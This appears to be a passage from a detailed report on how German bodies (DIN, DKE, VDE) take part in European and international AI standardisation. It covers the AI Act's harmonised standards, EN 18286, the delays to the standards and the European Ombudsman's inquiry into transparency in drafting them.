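One objection is that letter grades make contestable judgements look like measurements. The AI Ethics Impact Group agreed that the judgements are contestable. It wrote that nobody can logically derive criteria from a value, or indicators from criteria, and that people must negotiate the choice at every level. In its example, residents who drink from a lake want little phosphate in the water, while fishers want more because it feeds the fish. Both can appeal to "water quality". The group proposed having these arguments openly while setting up the scale. For VDE SPEC 90012, that answer is only partly convincing, because its project group published no draft and the procedure did not require all interested parties to take part.

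Values can also conflict, as when a more transparent system reveals more personal data. The label therefore gives each value its own letter and has no overall grade. Regulators can then set priorities for a particular use, and buyers can follow their own preferences.

The objection that the scale often rewards paperwork is harder to answer. The group had warned that rating only a company's processes invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large firms with well-staffed compliance departments, and it wanted to rate the systems' properties as well. VDE SPEC 90012 does include such properties, for example whether anyone can extract personal data from a model. But on the indicator for possible risks and harms, a manufacturer earns an A, the top grade, by documenting all risks well and making the documentation available to customers, even if the product is dangerous.

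## German work in SC 42 and JTC 21 and the standards for the EU AI Act

A harmonised standard, unlike VDE's label, can give a company legal protection under the AI Act, but Germany cannot write one alone. The European committee JTC 21 writes the standards for the Act, while SC 42 writes international AI standards. German experts take part in both committees mainly through one national committee.

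### The German mirror committee

DIN and DKE run this joint committee under the number NA 043-01-42 GA. Peter Deussen chairs it, with Lukas Höhndorf, Martin Meyer and Wei Wei as deputies. DIN's annual report for 2025 lists their names but not their employers.

In 2024 the committee set up four working groups because it had many projects and its experts had different interests. The groups cover basic standards and conformity, data, trustworthiness, and applications. All project discussions now take place in the working groups, and the parent committee only prepares for the European and international plenary meetings and hosts its members' discussions of standards policy.

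The parent committee met eight times in 2025, seven times online and once in Berlin. The working groups met 35 times in total. That makes 43 meetings, almost one a week, not counting European and international ones.

The German working groups are organised like those of SC 42, so the German group on data corresponds to SC 42's group on data. Other committees and groups cover some specialised subjects. For example, DIN's committee on AI in medicine follows the work on health, and a DKE group follows the work on functional safety. JTC 21 divides its work differently, with groups for operational, engineering and societal aspects, so the German side assigns its projects one by one.

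DIN's information technology committee writes purely national standards mainly to prepare international proposals. In June 2025 it founded a separate committee on resource-efficient software and AI, which is preparing a standard on how to account for the resources that AI applications and other software use. The new committee had no European or international counterpart in 2025, which gives Germany a chance to propose its own text.

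### From a comment to a vote

The German committee agrees on a position and sends delegates to argue for it. For example, if SC 42 circulates a draft on recording where training data came from, an expert from a hospital supplier might notice that it omits data bought from brokers and raise this in the German working group on data. Her point becomes a German comment if the group agrees; otherwise she cannot present it abroad as the German position.

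Each participating country has one vote in ISO and IEC, but CEN and CENELEC weight votes on standards by the size of the country. Germany therefore has more influence over JTC 21's standards than over SC 42's. It still needs allies, because CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries. Seven of these are outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye.

Losing a vote also matters more in Europe. DIN can decline to adopt an ISO standard, but it must adopt every European standard unchanged as a German one, even if Germany voted against it.

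Germans have also held posts in JTC 21. Sebastian Hallensleben, who worked on the VCIO model at VDE, chaired the committee in its early years. StandICT.eu lists Christian Grafenauer, from Germany, as convenor for EN 18286, the first standard written for the AI Act. A convenor leads the experts' discussions and can influence which problems they take up first, but has no extra vote.

Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, runs the secretariat of JTC 21, the European committee on AI. DIN runs the secretariats of the European committees on cybersecurity, quantum technologies and digital product passports, and its staff helped JTC 21's working groups with individual projects in 2025.

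### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985 the EU has tried to limit its product laws to essential requirements and leave the technical details to European standards. The European Commission described how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. JTC 21 writes a draft, and anyone may comment on it through a national standards body during a public enquiry. The national members normally hold a formal vote on the final text. The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

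Only this last step, citation, creates the presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the Act. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Until then, the company still has to show by other means that it meets the law. A company that chooses another method has to demonstrate its own compliance.

The Commission assesses the standards using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible, as DIN and DKE had also asked in the roadmap. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21's work but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

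If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a cited standard does not fully meet the legal requirements, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one, which is usually quicker than writing a new text. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, was an obvious candidate because Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system.

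The Commission examined this option and rejected it, finding that ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

A company's software might rank job applicants and place qualified people over 55 too low. Judged against the company's own objectives, the risk might be a few complaints and a lost customer, which could cost less than retraining the model. Under the Act, the unfair treatment of applicants is itself the risk. Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 42001 must also assess their systems' effects on people, but they have more freedom to decide which risks to accept.

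A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore creates no presumption of conformity. However, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 includes an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company can see which procedures it might reuse.

### EN 18286 from request to citation

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. In June 2025 it replaced that request with a version that matched the final Act. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small firms and groups representing society.

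By autumn 2025 the work was so late that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC intervened. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures the boards adopted in mid-October to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would then see the texts for information and final comments before the public enquiry.

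The boards also allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote if the enquiry produced a positive result. The committee would then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. This saves time, but if the German committee finds an error during the enquiry, it has to persuade enough other countries to reject the draft or accept that companies will use the flawed version first.

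EN 18286 was already close to enquiry. Its draft is dated October 2025, and national standards bodies issued their own versions for comment, including the draft DIN EN 18286 in Germany. In the draft, JTC 21 defines quality as compliance with all the requirements the Act places on providers.

The company with the hiring software therefore needs a written compliance strategy, clear responsibilities, and procedures for designing and testing the product. It must also check its suppliers, monitor the software after sale and report serious incidents. It may combine these procedures with an existing management system, and it can take its size into account as long as the level of protection stays the same. One annex describes how to consult affected people, in this case job applicants, about their fundamental rights. The annex is only informative, so the company can meet the standard without following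 it.

The approval stage closed on 11 June 2026. JTC 21 had edited the text since the enquiry. Some of the changes were small, such as removing "improvement" of the quality management system from the scope. The consumer organisation ANEC had contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists 12 July as the date the standard was adopted. The Commission cited the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 on 14 October.

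EN 18286 mainly concerns Article 17 of the EU AI Act and, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers a company's procedures, not the performance of its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything".

The legal position is less simple than the announcement suggests, even for Article 17. In its 2025 request, the Commission said the presumption under Article 40 covers Articles 9 to 15, which do not include quality management. Yet it had considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could create a presumption for Article 17. Companies should therefore check the standard's citation and its Annex ZA, which relates its content to the Act, before relying on it for a particular requirement.

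EN 18286 also does not fully fit the Commission's own checklist, under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The draft has clauses on competence and resources, which are hard to avoid because Article 17 itself requires a management system.

### The remaining standards and the delay

The standards that deal more directly with AI systems are taking longer. The one on risk management, prEN 18228, was still a working draft in October 2025. JTC 21 refers readers of the EN 18286 draft to prEN 18228 for more detail on fundamental rights, so the delay matters for EN 18286 too. The cybersecurity standard, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), is further along; its Slovenian edition is dated July 2026. Logging, the subject of prEN 18229-1, was among the areas still to come when CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286.

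DIN attributes the delay to greater difficulty reaching consensus. Its information technology committee worked on four of the Commission's standardization requests in 2025 and reported such difficulty only for the one on AI. The standards for digital product passports made good progress despite controversial discussions, so disagreement alone does not explain the delay.

AI standards may be harder to agree on because they involve more than technical choices. Experts writing a test for hiring software have to decide how much worse it may perform for one group of applicants than for another, and they can't settle that by measuring the difference. The problems that the Commission found in February 2025 must also have taken time to fix, because experts had to add missing detail and make the drafts fit together.

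The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, ten weeks before the Commission cited the first standard. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law will now apply from 2 August 2028.

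The postponement gives companies time to use the standards once they exist, but job applicants have to wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection.

The regulation also moved machinery, a central German industry, to sectoral rules. For a maker of packaging machines with an AI-based safety function, the Machinery Regulation now matters more than the AI Act's high-risk requirements. For such companies, the committees that write machinery standards will probably become more important and JTC 21's standards less directly relevant.

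The Commission can also write "common specifications" itself if the harmonised standards are inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, although it was considering guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not meet the legal requirements.

### Criticism of closed drafting

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public could not see who was writing them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and have consultants name their clients. It also asked for access to the minutes and working documents.

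The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that CEN and CENELEC have to make broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She also cited a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

The Commission replied that industry's expertise was necessary and that industry did not make up most of JTC 21. In a survey begun in March 2025, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities and universities or counted as independent. But an "independent" expert may be a consultant to technology companies, and a headcount does not show who wrote the text.

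Outsiders cannot easily check which companies employ the committee's experts. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from meetings that is not in the official minutes. The Commission wrote that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, which for a German expert is DIN or DKE.

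Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those that govern the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that the rules' ban on conflicts of interest would exclude companies that make AI systems. That is a good argument against the ban but not against disclosure, since requiring experts to name their employers would exclude nobody. The Commission also argued that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that drafts do not become part of EU law until the Commission cites the finished standard.

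CEN and CENELEC answered that their rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies, but that every draft goes through an enquiry open to all interested parties. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, and pointed to a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

Groups outside big business have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group for quality management and risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. The EU helps fund this work with an average of 1.37 million euros a year for ANEC and 366,000 euros for the trade unions, although these grants cover all their standards work, not only AI. The public cannot learn from this information which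 companies the other experts work for.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that important questions about transparency remained. She noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had ruled on access to finished standards but not on minutes or lists of participants.

She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them. She still made several suggestions for greater openness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published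 two days after the inquiry closed, asks the Commission to use the means it has to encourage more transparency. This leaves much of the decision with CEN, CENELEC and their national members, including DIN and DKE.
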